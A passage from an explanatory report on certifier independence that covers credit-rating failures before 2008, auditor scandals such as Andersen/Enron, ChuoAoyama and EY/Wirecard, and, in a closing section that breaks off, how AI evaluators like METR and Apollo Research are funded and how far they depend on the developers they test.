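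Shopping for ratings also works only if agencies make different mistakes. If they all use the same wrong assumption about house prices, a second rating gives the issuer almost no extra choice and the reader almost no extra protection.

### What happened to the AAA ratings

According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave investment-grade ratings to tens of thousands of mortgage securities and CDOs. In mid-2007 they began downgrading these securities, first hundreds and then thousands. The downgrades forced some holders to sell because they were allowed to own only investment-grade securities, and helped bring down the market in subprime debt.

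Agencies eventually cut the vast majority of the AAA ratings to junk. Jeon and Lovo cite a count of 36,346 downgraded tranches among those Moody's had rated.

The immediate cause of the ratings' failure was the assumption about correlation. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US government set up to investigate the collapse, the CDO models relied on successful loans in one region to offset losses in another. Instead, borrowers defaulted in large numbers across the country. The Commission calculated that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. Fitch, the third large agency, used a model in 2007 that assumed house prices would keep rising. Jeon and Lovo cite the finding that the model would break down if prices fell by 2%.

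The agencies had published their criteria for rating subprime securities, but Bolton and colleagues quote Ashcraft and Schuermann's view that investors lacked the ability to judge how well the agencies' models worked. *Believe Only What You See*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, treats bond ratings as verifiable and structured-finance ratings as effectively unverifiable, partly because structured-finance products were newer and more complex.

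Readers of a published rating method also learn little about how the agency departs from it. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compares the share of each of 916 CDOs that a leading agency's own model would have rated AAA with the share that the agency did rate AAA.

The agency often made the AAA share larger than its model implied. The usual reasons for an adjustment, such as a better manager or extra protection for investors, explained little of the difference. The adjustments were largest where the model implied the smallest AAA share, and deals with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely.

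An investor who studied the published model carefully would still have missed these adjustments. They are the strongest evidence that the agencies did not simply follow a bad formula, because the errors that came from outside the formula also favoured the client.

### Error or conflict of interest

The agencies nevertheless blamed error. Risk.net's *Rating agencies "sold their souls"* reports that Deven Sharma, then president of Standard & Poor's, told Congress that "virtually no one" had anticipated what was happening. Jerome Fons, a former Moody's economist, testified at the same hearings that conflicts of interest were largely to blame.

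Sharma had a point, because banks that arranged these securities kept many of them and lost enormous sums. They probably wouldn't have kept so many if they had known how unreliable the ratings were. Skreta and Veldkamp accept that an honest mistake could explain the ratings, but only if many raters made the same one. Complexity alone should have made some ratings too low as well as others too high.

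The Senate subcommittee lists inaccurate models and inadequate resources among the causes, as well as the drive for market share and pressure from investment banks. The first two are hard to separate from the others, because an agency that earns more with a lenient model has little reason to look for faults in it or to hire people who might find them. Its analysts can sincerely believe in a model that stayed in use only because nobody was rewarded for questioning it.

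Earlier evidence from corporate bonds helps isolate the effect of who pays for ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's switched to charging issuers.

When only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap closed. Its ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, because the expected fee was high or the issuer's credit was weak.

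Comparing Standard & Poor's with Moody's rules out the explanation that the bonds themselves had improved, since both agencies would have noticed. The comparison does not establish which ratings were more accurate, because Standard & Poor's may have been too harsh when investors paid it. Even so, its ratings apparently depended on who was paying, which should not affect a rating.

### Do more agencies help?

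Skreta and Veldkamp expect ratings shopping to get worse as the number of agencies grows, because issuers can collect more opinions and each may cost less. Bolton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing one agency with two. A second rating could give investors more information, but under a broad range of conditions the harm from letting the issuer publish only the better rating is greater than this benefit. Both results support Strausz's case for concentration, although his argument was about how much a certifier has to lose.

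In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested the effect of competition on corporate bond ratings. Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated the market, but Fitch grew quickly after a series of mergers, and faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to see how the two older agencies responded.

In industries where Fitch had gained more market share, the older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also matched the yields investors demanded less closely and predicted default less well. These last two findings matter because higher ratings alone could mean that companies had become safer. But Fitch did not choose its industries at random, and something else about them could have affected both its growth and the ratings.

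In insurance, by contrast, a new rating agency applied stricter standards than the incumbent. Jeon and Lovo cite research by Doherty and colleagues on Standard & Poor's entry into the rating of insurers, which only A. M. Best had rated before. A strict newcomer could find customers because a strong insurer gains from a certificate that weaker ones cannot get.

Jeon and Lovo's own model adds a reason to doubt newcomers that must build a reputation quickly. A patient monopolist can commit to truthful ratings, and investors eventually learn how accurate it is. An entrant that must reach a certain reputation within a fixed time or go out of business cannot credibly make the same commitment, so investors cannot learn from its ratings how good its research is.

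Whether competition improves certification seems to depend on what the client needs. An issuer that needs to convince sceptical investors may look for a strict certifier, but one that needs only a certain grade will look for the cheapest way to get it.

### The case for letting the seller pay

Having buyers pay for ratings also has drawbacks, even though the failure of the AAA ratings made issuer-pays look indefensible. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, find that certification reveals more about quality when sellers pay for it than when buyers do.

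A seller with a good product buys a certificate to prove its quality, so buyers infer that products without certificates are worse. Buyers, by contrast, use certification to check sellers they suspect. If every seller charged a fair price, no buyer would pay to check, and sellers of bad products could start to overcharge. Some sellers must therefore keep overcharging for checks to be worth buying, and the market never becomes fully transparent.

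Stahl and Strausz also find that certifiers earn more when sellers pay, so in their model the market arrives at the better arrangement without regulation. But they assume that the certifier is honest. Their result is a good reason to have sellers pay if something else keeps the certifier honest, and it doesn't show that the rating agencies were honest.

Skreta and Veldkamp argue that ratings shopping would distort prices much less if investors paid, because investors would have little reason to hide unfavourable ratings from themselves. But the copying that helped to end this arrangement in the 1970s would still be a problem.

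### Certificates that nobody has to believe

Most of these arguments assume that demand for a certificate depends on someone believing it. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy disputed this for credit ratings in 1999. He argued that rating agencies sell regulatory licences, meaning that a rating has value because a rule requires it, whether or not anyone believes it.

American regulators had been giving ratings this kind of value for decades. Jeon and Lovo trace the practice to 1930, when the Federal Reserve began using ratings to judge the risk of banks' bond portfolios. In 1936 another regulator restricted national banks to buying bonds that at least two rating manuals classed as investment grade.

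In 1975 the SEC let brokers set aside less capital against bonds with high ratings, but it counted only ratings from agencies it recognised. It recognised Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch immediately and few others afterwards. Rules for money market funds and insurers later relied on the SEC's list of recognised agencies.

Kisgen and Strahan, whom Jeon and Lovo cite, measured the effect of the licence using the SEC's 2003 addition of the Canadian agency Dominion to its list. Yields on bonds that Dominion rated responded most strongly near the border between investment grade and junk, where rules based on ratings matter most. Any increase in investors' confidence in Dominion's analysts after SEC approval would not explain why the effect was concentrated there.

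A regulatory licence weakens the discipline of reputation in a way that is easy to calculate. If rules guarantee a fraction *L* of an agency's income whatever people think of it, exposure can cost it at most 1−*L*. It will refuse a client's request for a false rating only if

*s* ≤ *q*(1−*L*)

A client that supplies 10% of a rating agency's income can get the rating it wants if the chance of exposure is below 10% and no regulatory licence guarantees any of the agency's income. If rules guarantee 60% of that income, the threshold rises to 25%.

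The licence also changes what issuers want. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that legal requirements to hold highly rated assets put pressure on agencies to inflate ratings. A bank that needs AAA securities to satisfy a regulator may accept a generous rating if it doesn't expect the securities to default. Some of the investors that Bolton and colleagues model as trusting may have relied on ratings because their regulators did.

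The regulatory licence does not explain all the demand for ratings. Bill Gross, who ran the bond investor Pimco, publicly ridiculed the agencies in 2007 for giving high ratings to bad mortgage securities. But Pimco still required ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's for many of its investments in 2014, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Credit rating industry dodges reforms despite role financial meltdown* (2014). Private contracts and investment guidelines also refer to ratings, so an agency can remain necessary as a common reference even when nobody orders its customers to use it. Jeon and Lovo conclude that ratings draw value from both reputation and regulation.

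### What the failure cost the agencies

The three large rating agencies remained dominant after 2007, although investors stopped buying many of the products they rated and Moody's lost more than half its structured-finance revenue. If reputation had worked as Strausz's model assumes, investors would have abandoned the agencies. Regulators recognised seven new agencies between 2003 and 2008, but Jeon and Lovo found that this had little effect on the dominance of the established ones.

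All three agencies rated Enron as investment grade until a few days before its bankruptcy in 2001, yet the industry's revenue grew by an average of 17% a year from 1998 to 2005. An agency in 2006 therefore had little reason to fear that another failure would ruin it.

Lawsuits also penalized the rating agencies, but only years later. In 2015 Standard & Poor's agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the US Justice Department and a group of states over its ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs. Moody's settled similar claims in 2017 for about $864 million. Neither agency admitted in its settlement that it had broken the law.

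The $864 million settlement equaled about 15 months of Moody's profit at the 2007 level. Hunt thought 11% to 12% a year was a reasonable cost of capital for the firm, and at that discount rate, that amount due ten years later was worth about $290 million in 2007. Even an agency that had foreseen the settlement exactly might have expected to profit from the ratings.

A later episode suggests that a damaged reputation can make a certifier less strict. In *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, Baghai and Becker studied what Standard & Poor's did after a procedural mistake shut it out of a large part of the market for rating commercial mortgage securities. Several agencies rated most of these securities, so Baghai and Becker could compare Standard & Poor's ratings with those of its rivals on the same deals. They found that Standard & Poor's eased its standards relative to its rivals and won back some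 of the business at the same time.

The timing of the easing and the recovery does not prove that one caused the other, but it is consistent with the incentives of issuer-pays. A certifier that has lost investors' trust can regain it only through years of accurate ratings, but it can please issuers with its next rating. The buyers in Strausz's model would have refused to accept the lenient ratings, but in this market the issuers hired the rating agencies.

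### Private ratings of private credit

The debate about ratings shopping returned in 2025 over private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and insurers make directly to companies. Many of these loans have private letter ratings, which the agency gives only to the borrower and selected investors, so the public can see neither the rating nor the evidence for it.

American life insurers hold many such loans, and a better rating generally lets them set aside less capital, so the regulatory licence is valuable to the insurer as well as the borrower. Because the ratings are confidential, outsiders struggle to compare agencies or count their failures, which makes *q* smaller.

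The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the organisation of American state insurance regulators, found in a report that private ratings of 109 securities averaged nearly three notches higher than its own staff's assessments. It later removed the report from its website. In November 2025 Colm Kelleher, chairman of the bank UBS, compared the insurers' search for favourable ratings with what had happened to subprime debt before 2008.

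The comparison of 109 securities is suggestive but far from conclusive, because the sample was small and regulators' staff may be too cautious about unusual loans that a specialist agency understands better. Only defaults can show who was right, and private loans can take years to default, especially when lenders agree to postpone payments. Under rules due to take effect in 2026, the association's staff can challenge a rating they consider at least three notches too generous. This lets outsiders with access to the loan documents object before the borrower fails.

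## Arthur Andersen, and whether lost reputation punishes those who sign

The three large rating agencies still dominated their market after 2008, but Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, did not survive its own failure. In 2001 it had about 85,000 partners and staff worldwide, 28,000 of them in the United States. By the end of August 2002 it had closed its American practice of auditing public companies. The US government indicted the firm before most of its clients had left, so it is hard to isolate how much lost trust contributed to its collapse.

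### A record of failures before Enron

Andersen was the world's fifth-largest accounting firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Andersen Could Face SEC Sanction, Suits Over Enron Accounting Error* (2001). It had audited Enron, a Houston gas and electricity trader, since Enron's creation by merger in 1985.

*Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) lists a series of Andersen scandals before Enron. Andersen paid $90 million in 1999 to settle claims over Colonial Realty, a Connecticut property company bankrupted by fraud. In 2001 it agreed to pay $110 million to shareholders of the appliance maker Sunbeam. The SEC found that Andersen had knowingly or recklessly issued false audit reports on Waste Management, a client since 1971, which had to correct its earnings by $1.43 billion. Andersen settled that case in June 2001 without admitting wrongdoing. It paid a $7 million fine and accepted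 a permanent injunction against further violations of securities law.

Some clients may have noticed. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) cites Ball's report that Andersen began to lose clients in 2000 and early 2001, before Enron's problems became public. Inside the firm, the scandals did less damage to careers. The SEC suspended one partner for improper professional conduct in the Waste Management case. By the time the SEC announced the sanctions, Andersen had promoted him to managing partner of global risk management, a job that included limiting the firm's exposure to lawsuits.

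### What Enron was worth to Andersen

Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its 2000 audit. Companies in the Dow Jones industrial index that had reported their audit fees paid an average of $9 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Audit Fee Raises Some Brows* (2002), which suggested that Enron's fee reflected the complexity and possibly the risk of the work. Andersen also sold Enron consulting, and The Independent put the total at $56 million a year.

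Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9.3 billion, so Enron supplied 0.6% of it. *CFO* reported that Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, dismissed the idea that Enron's fees had made the firm less vigilant. His position is plausible for the firm as a whole. The condition *s* ≤ *q* implies that a firm that gets 0.6% of its revenue from a client should refuse to approve that client's false accounts if it sees at least a 0.6% chance of exposure.

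Enron mattered far more to Andersen's Houston office, which ran the audit, than to the firm as a whole. At the firm's average revenue of about $109,000 per person, Enron's fees would have equalled roughly 26% of the office's revenue if it had 2,000 people, and 51% if it had 1,000. The office would have needed about 3,400 people for Enron's fees to fall to the 15% limit suggested by the Australian standard. Other offices did some of the work, which would reduce these percentages, but Enron's share of revenue was clearly many times larger in Houston than across the firm.

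David Duncan, the partner who led the Enron work, probably depended on Enron for most of his standing in the firm. If so, he could have gained by approving false accounts unless exposure was very likely.

How the firm pays its partners affects how far their interests depart from its own. Suppose a fraction *w* of a partner's pay depends on keeping one client and the rest depends on the firm's total profit. The client supplies a fraction *s* of that profit, and exposure would cost the partner everything. Refusing the client then costs the partner

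*w* + (1−*w*)*s*

With *s* at 0.6%, a partner paid entirely from the firm's total profit would refuse once the chance of exposure reached 0.6%, just as the firm would. That threshold rises to 10.5% if a tenth of the partner's pay depends on the client, and to just over 50% if half does. The fractions are invented, but they show how a modest personal stake in one client can cancel the advantage of belonging to a firm with thousands of other clients.

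DeAngelo's argument that large audit firms are more independent therefore depends on who makes the decision. Losing Andersen's reputation would hurt partners in every office. The people who dealt with Enron would have borne most of the loss if Enron had left, but only part of the loss if Andersen were ruined.

### Objections that the client could overrule

Large firms try to solve this problem by giving difficult decisions to people who do not depend on the client. Andersen's Professional Standards Group advised audit teams on technical questions. According to Brickey, Andersen let Enron's managers overrule the group on accounting issues. One member, Carl Bass, questioned Enron's aggressive accounting. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, asked Andersen to remove Bass from consultations on the account, and Andersen did.

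Causey had worked at Andersen himself. An examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court counted more than 85 accountants who left Andersen for jobs at Enron between 1989 and 2000. The prospect of such a job benefits the individual auditor instead of the firm, and fee totals don't include it.

A captive local office does not fully explain Andersen's conduct. In February 2001, Andersen's accountants met and discussed the conflict of interest of Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, who also earned money from a partnership that did business with Enron. According to Fox News (2015), Andersen decided to keep Enron as a client, estimating that the fees could reach $100 million a year and that the risks were manageable.

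Even $100 million would have been only about 1% of Andersen's revenue, so giving up Enron would have cost the firm little. Perhaps Andersen thought exposure was very unlikely, or relied on the people closest to the client to judge the danger. Some partners may also have believed that Enron's accounting was defensible. All of these possibilities are consistent with an estimate that the risk was manageable.

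### Shredding, conviction and reversal

On October 16, 2001, Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and told analysts that it would reduce shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. The SEC opened an inquiry the next day. On October 23, Duncan called an urgent meeting, and his team began destroying documents about Enron on a large scale. The destruction stopped on November 9, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena. By then Enron had admitted overstating its earnings by $586 million over four and a half years.

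Nancy Temple, a lawyer at Andersen, had suggested in an October 12 email that the Enron team be reminded of the firm's document policy, which called for destroying audit papers that were not part of the final file. Andersen later presented the shredding as routine compliance. Brickey finds this hard to reconcile with the evidence that Andersen had never enforced the policy, and with Andersen's statement in January 2002 that the scale of the destruction removed "any doubt" that staff had violated the policy.

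Morrison (2004), a retired accountant who began her career at Andersen, defends the firm. She maintains that its staff destroyed duplicates of old memos, old magazines and requests for charitable contributions. Outsiders cannot fully verify this because the documents are gone. A certifier that keeps its evidence private also controls much of the evidence against itself, and can reduce *q* after the fact by destroying it.

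Andersen disclosed the shredding on January 10, 2002, and Enron dismissed it a week later. The Justice Department negotiated a possible settlement with Andersen for weeks, but Andersen would not admit guilt as a firm. On March 14 the department unsealed an indictment charging the firm with obstruction of justice. Duncan pleaded guilty in April, and a jury convicted the firm in June.

In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. It held that the judge's instructions had allowed jurors to convict Andersen without finding that it knew it was doing wrong or that the shredding was linked to a particular official proceeding. Brickey, writing before the decision, had dismissed as contrived Andersen's argument that no proceeding was pending when the shredding began. The Court agreed with her that none had to be pending, but said that Andersen must at least have had a particular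 one in mind. The Court did not consider whether the audits were sound, and by then Andersen no longer had an audit practice.

### The share prices of Andersen's other clients

If investors rely on an auditor's reputation, news that damages that reputation should lower the value of the auditor's other clients, because their accounts become less believable. Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, tested this with an event study, which compares the change in a company's share price over a few days with the change predicted from the whole market's movement. The difference is the abnormal return.

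Chaney and Philipich studied 284 of Andersen's clients, all in the S&P 1500 index of American companies. In the three days after Andersen admitted the shredding, the clients' shares fell about 2%. The average loss was $37.1 million per company, or about $10.5 billion in total. Clients of the Houston office lost 4%, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies’ market value* (2002).

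Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, offer a different explanation. Oil prices fell sharply on the same days, and Andersen's mix of client industries differed from that of the other large audit firms. Suppose that energy companies make up 30% of one auditor's clients and 10% of another's, and that energy shares fall by 5% while others do not move. Shares in the first auditor's clients will fall by one percentage point more on average, even if no investor has changed their opinion of either auditor.

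Nelson and colleagues found that oil prices and industry mix together explained why Andersen's clients lost more than those of its rivals, and why its Houston clients lost more than the rest. They also found little evidence around two other Enron-related events that investors had marked down Andersen's clients because of its reputation. Their explanation seems stronger because it accounts for both differences. Investors may still have reacted to the shredding, but a modest loss of trust could be too small to detect among large movements in energy shares.

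Even a real fall in clients' share prices would be hard to interpret. In the United States, shareholders can sue an auditor if a company's accounts prove false, so a rich auditor provides a kind of insurance. Its clients' shares may fall because investors expect less compensation from a weakened firm, or because changing auditors costs money. *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment* (Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou, 2006) found that the market also reacted negatively to Andersen's clients when news of the indictment came out, but by then clients had good reason to expect to need another auditor.

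### Whether lost trust or the indictment ended the firm

Clients' decisions are a more direct test than share prices. In *Who Cares about Auditor Reputation?*, Barton (2005) found that about 95% of the Andersen clients in his sample did not change auditors until after the firm was indicted.

The number of clients that left understates the early damage, because large clients were among the first to leave. Delta Air Lines, FedEx, Freddie Mac and Merck all left before the Justice Department unsealed the indictment. Brickey reports that Andersen was preparing to lose up to a quarter of its American revenue even if it escaped prosecution. The time of year may also have delayed some departures. Most American companies close their books in December, so a client that dismissed Andersen in January would have had to replace it in the middle of an audit.

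Barton found that companies with more analysts, press coverage and institutional shareholders left Andersen sooner, mostly for another of the five largest accounting firms. They seem to have cared more about how their auditor's name looked to others. Michael Jensen's study of about 900 Andersen clients, described in the University of Michigan's *Client defections*, found that departures also spread. Companies were more likely to leave after large clients or companies near Andersen's headquarters had left, and after the press had covered earlier departures.

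A client might therefore leave an auditor it still trusts because staying has become embarrassing. This makes the penalty for lost reputation hard to predict. A certifier may lose hardly any business after several failures, as Andersen apparently did before 2001, and then lose a great deal once a few prominent clients leave.

After the indictment, distrust was no longer clients' only reason to leave Andersen. Under SEC rules, a felony conviction would disqualify the firm from auditing public companies unless the SEC granted a waiver, which it had not promised. Even clients that thought Andersen's work was excellent risked being left without a lawful auditor. Regulation had guaranteed demand for audits by approved firms, and now Andersen's likely loss of approval was driving clients away.

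Brickey concludes that Andersen's own failings brought it down. She points to its failed audits, pending lawsuits and early loss of clients, and doubts that it could have survived them all. Andersen's lawyers had argued that an indictment would be a death sentence. The timing of the clients' departures supports the lawyers' view of the immediate cause, but Brickey is right that Andersen was already in serious trouble. Former Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker had proposed rescuing it by replacing its leaders and separating auditing from consulting. His plan depended on the Justice Department dropping the prosecution, which it did not do, so nobody learned whether clients would have accepted a reformed firm.

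In 2005 KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing in creating tax shelters that helped clients evade $2.5 billion in taxes. The Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution instead of indicting the firm, and KPMG stayed in business. This suggests that a large accounting firm can survive an admission of serious misconduct if it keeps its right to audit. The comparison with Andersen is only partial, because selling tax shelters is weaker evidence of poor auditing than approving Enron's accounts was.

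### KPMG and ComROAD

German law set a relatively low cap on the damages investors could win from an auditor, so investors there had less reason to value an auditor as someone to sue. A German scandal is therefore a cleaner test of reputation than Enron.

ComROAD was a small German maker of navigation systems. From 1998 to 2000 it attributed between 63% and 97% of its sales to VT Electronics, a Hong Kong company that apparently did not exist, according to Accountancy Age's *KPMG dragged into German fraud* (2002). KPMG, which had approved the accounts, withdrew its opinions for all three years and resigned in February 2002. It had also helped ComROAD prepare its cash-flow statements, though it said it had not audited them.

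Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008), in *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?*, found abnormal returns of −3% among KPMG's German clients around events in the ComROAD scandal. The losses were larger for companies likely to have a greater need for a trustworthy audit. More clients than usual also left KPMG that year, but most were small companies that had recently listed their shares, like ComROAD.

Skinner and Srinivasan point out that KPMG may have wanted to drop such clients. An auditor embarrassed by one small, newly listed company may decide that others like it are too risky. The departures would then reflect KPMG's caution rather than its clients' loss of trust. The fall in share prices is harder to explain that way, but the scandal Weber and colleagues studied emerged gradually in the press, so it is harder to tell when investors learned of each development.

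### ChuoAoyama and Kanebo

Skinner and Srinivasan studied a larger scandal in Japan, where investors rarely sued auditors. ChuoAoyama was the Japanese affiliate of PwC and one of the country's largest audit firms. In April 2005 its client Kanebo, a cosmetics company, revealed that it had overstated income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) over five years. Three of ChuoAoyama's auditors later admitted taking part in the fraud.

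In May 2006 the financial regulator ordered ChuoAoyama to suspend its audit business for two months from July. PwC responded by setting up a smaller firm, Aarata, which it presented as better, and giving the rest of ChuoAoyama a new name, Misuzu.

ChuoAoyama had 469 listed clients in the fiscal year before the suspension. The following year, ChuoAoyama and its two successors had a combined 362. Client turnover at ChuoAoyama was 23.7%, compared with around 1% at the other large firms in most years.

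Clients sometimes change firms just to follow the partners they know. Japanese partners sign audit reports in their own names, so Skinner and Srinivasan could check whether this had happened. None of the companies that left for firms outside the PwC network in 2006 kept any of their signing partners, but many clients did move with their partners after Misuzu announced its closure the next year. The companies that left in 2006 therefore seem to have been looking for better audits, or at least for auditors without a connection to ChuoAoyama. Larger companies and those with greater growth prospects were more likely to leave.

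Even so, clients were slow to react. ChuoAoyama had been implicated in three other accounting frauds before Kanebo. During fiscal 2005, prosecutors searched its offices and indicted its auditors, and its board resigned, yet its number of listed clients fell only from 471 to 469. Companies left in large numbers only after the regulator suspended the firm. As Skinner and Srinivasan acknowledge, the suspension also made leaving easier, because clients had to find an interim auditor anyway.

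Most clients also came back. Of the 453 whose decisions Skinner and Srinivasan could date, 298 returned after the suspension, including 99 that had not hired an interim auditor. The average effect on clients' shares across 11 events in the scandal was −0.15%, so investors seemed almost indifferent. Skinner and Srinivasan warn that an event study could easily miss a larger effect because the news emerged over such a long period.

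The threat of losing a quarter of its clients would still deter a firm that decided as a whole. If ChuoAoyama's 469 clients had been of equal size, each would have supplied 0.2% of its income. Since the firm would have lost 23.7% of its business if exposed, it would have had reason to refuse to give a false opinion if the chance of exposure was at least 0.9%. The three auditors who helped Kanebo evidently based their decisions on other considerations.

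The international PwC network protected its name at the expense of a local firm. It moved some of its most important clients, including Sony and Toyota, to Aarata. In December 2006 accounting irregularities emerged at Nikko Cordial, another client of the old firm, and two months later PwC announced that Misuzu would close. Samuel DiPiazza, who then ran PwC, said it had given up a large amount of business to protect the quality of its work. An international network that can drop a discredited affiliate limits how much its other firms suffer for that affiliate's audits.

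### EY after Wirecard

EY's German firm survived an audit failure about as conspicuous as Andersen's. Wirecard, a payments company near Munich, joined the DAX index of Germany's largest listed companies in 2018. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. In June 2020 EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts because €1.9 billion that Wirecard claimed to hold in Asian banks appeared not to exist. Wirecard filed for insolvency within days.

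The Financial Times reported that for years EY did not ask a Singapore bank directly whether it held large sums for Wirecard, and relied instead on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. Readers of EY's audit opinions could not tell that it had skipped this ordinary step.

Some prominent clients left EY, including Commerzbank and the fund manager DWS. In April 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000, fined five of its auditors, and barred the firm for two years from taking on new audits of companies of public interest, a category that includes listed companies and banks. German law at the time capped an auditor's liability for a negligent audit of a listed company at €4 million, but the cap did not apply to intentional wrongdoing. Investors and Wirecard's insolvency administrator have sued EY for far larger sums.

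The form of the official penalty may help explain why EY kept most of its business while ChuoAoyama lost a quarter of its clients. Japan's two-month suspension forced ChuoAoyama's existing clients to look elsewhere temporarily, whereas Germany's ban restricted new business, so EY's existing clients could stay. Unlike Andersen, EY also did not face a criminal charge that threatened its right to audit.

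A large company that distrusts EY also has few alternatives. After Andersen's collapse, only four firms could readily audit the biggest multinationals. One of the other three may already audit a competitor, and another may sell the company consulting that would compromise its independence as an auditor. Barnett saw this weakness in concentrated markets, and prosecutors may add to it by hesitating to reduce the number of firms to three.

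### Who pays when an auditor loses its name

When Andersen collapsed, its 28,000 American partners and employees suffered, though few of them had worked on Enron's account and even fewer had shredded documents. Andersen's lawyers made this point repeatedly when they argued against prosecution. The same point is also an economic objection to relying on reputation, because a punishment spread so widely does little to deter the few who make the decisions.

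The people responsible faced some consequences. Andersen fired Duncan, suspended three others and relieved four senior Houston partners of management duties, according to The Independent's *Andersen is drawn into Enron controversy*. A court let Duncan withdraw his guilty plea after the Supreme Court's decision. In the Waste Management case, the SEC had fined the lead partner $50,000 and suspended him from practice before it for at least five years. The suspension probably mattered more to him than the fine, but it came several years after the last false report.

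Other Andersen auditors may have learned from the collapse. BYU Marriott's *BYU Study* describes research that found former Andersen auditors outperforming their peers 20 years later. The researchers think living through the collapse made them more sceptical and less willing to give in to clients. But the auditors who stayed in the profession that long may have been better than those who left. Any improvement also came too late to help people who had relied on Enron's accounts.

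### Whether reputation still disciplines auditors

Jonathan Karpoff thinks that markets punish dishonesty severely. According to a University of Washington article on his research, companies that committed fraud lost an average of $60.8 million in market value, and fines and other legal costs explained only 5.5% of that loss. Karpoff attributed the rest to lost sales and higher costs, and thought that the same process explained why Andersen had lost clients.

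*Financial Crime and Punishment*, a review of 111 event studies, concluded that the literature had overstated the fall in share prices after companies' financial crimes more than threefold. If Karpoff's figure were three times too high, the true fall would be about $20 million and legal costs would explain 16% of it. Most of the loss would still have other causes, so his main conclusion could still hold. But his figures are for companies that committed fraud, whose customers and lenders deal with them directly. They don't show that a careless auditor's clients will punish it as heavily.

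Jonathan Macey, a law professor at Yale, takes nearly the opposite view. In *The Death of Corporate Reputation* (2013), he argues that reputation once disciplined auditors, rating agencies and investment banks, but largely no longer does. He thinks regulation has replaced it, because companies now buy audits and ratings to comply with rules, and investors look to regulators to guarantee quality. He also argues that professionals now depend more on their own reputations than on their firm's, so they have less reason to protect the firm.

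In an earlier article with Hillary Sale, Macey applied similar reasoning to accounting firms. A partner whose career depends on one large client can easily come to serve that client's interests. American accounting firms had also become limited liability partnerships, which protect partners' personal wealth if a colleague's audit goes wrong, so partners have less reason to watch one another. Andersen fits this description well, since it was a limited liability partnership and let a client remove one of the few people in the firm who were resisting that client.

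The studies cannot settle whether reputation has decayed, because that requires comparing different periods, and almost all the evidence here comes from scandals between 2001 and 2006. One exception is research by Lennox, cited by Skinner and Srinivasan, which found that clients generally did not leave the auditors responsible for British audit failures between 1987 and 1994. This counts slightly against Macey, because it suggests that weak punishment is not new, at least in Britain.

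Some clients in Germany and Japan left their auditors even though lawsuits hardly mattered there, which contradicts the strongest version of Macey's claim, that nobody cares about an auditor's reputation any more. But in Japan clients left mainly after an official penalty, which suggests that regulation and reputation can work together. A regulator can make a hidden failure public and force clients to reconsider their auditor when they had not done so on their own.

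None of these studies measures deterrence directly. They cover what happened after exposure, so they cannot show how many false opinions auditors refused to give for fear of being exposed. A heavy penalty is consistent with honest firms that rarely incur it, but also with partners who ignore it because it would fall on the firm.

A better test would follow the partners themselves, to see whether those who sign failed audits later lose clients and income, and whether those who refuse an important client lose more. Germany, Japan and Taiwan publish the names of the auditors who sign, so researchers there could at least study what happens to partners after a failed audit. *Study of Auditor Reputation under the Dual Attestation System in Taiwan* (Tseng, 2014) found that three severe audit failures hurt the share prices of the audit firms' other clients. Refusals are harder to study, because a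 partner who quietly refuses to sign and loses the client leaves no failed audit to examine.

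## What AI evaluators depend on and what their record shows

An audit firm depends on its clients mainly for fees. An AI evaluator may charge nothing and still need a developer's unreleased models, free computing and confidential records, which the developer can withhold next time. An evaluator's income alone therefore doesn't show how free it is to disappoint a developer.

### What the main evaluators live on

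METR gets most of its income from donations by foundations, individuals and pooled charitable funds. The UK government's AI Security Institute is also a donor, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR has taken no money from AI companies. It once allowed limited gifts from their individual employees, but now refuses those too. But it uses "significant free tokens" from developers, for its own research as well as for evaluations.

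Free tokens are a payment in kind. If a developer stopped supplying them, METR could use donors' money to buy access to models already on sale, but not to an unreleased model, its unedited reasoning, or the engineers who trained it.

Apollo Research generally asks the party that commissions an evaluation to pay fair market value, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses work if the pay depends on the result. It also refuses separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it keeps any employee with a financial interest in an organisation off evaluations of that organisation.

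Irregular is a venture-backed security company that builds tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, so it needs no fees from developers. But *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's agreements with the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, as voluntary, so OpenAI could end them.

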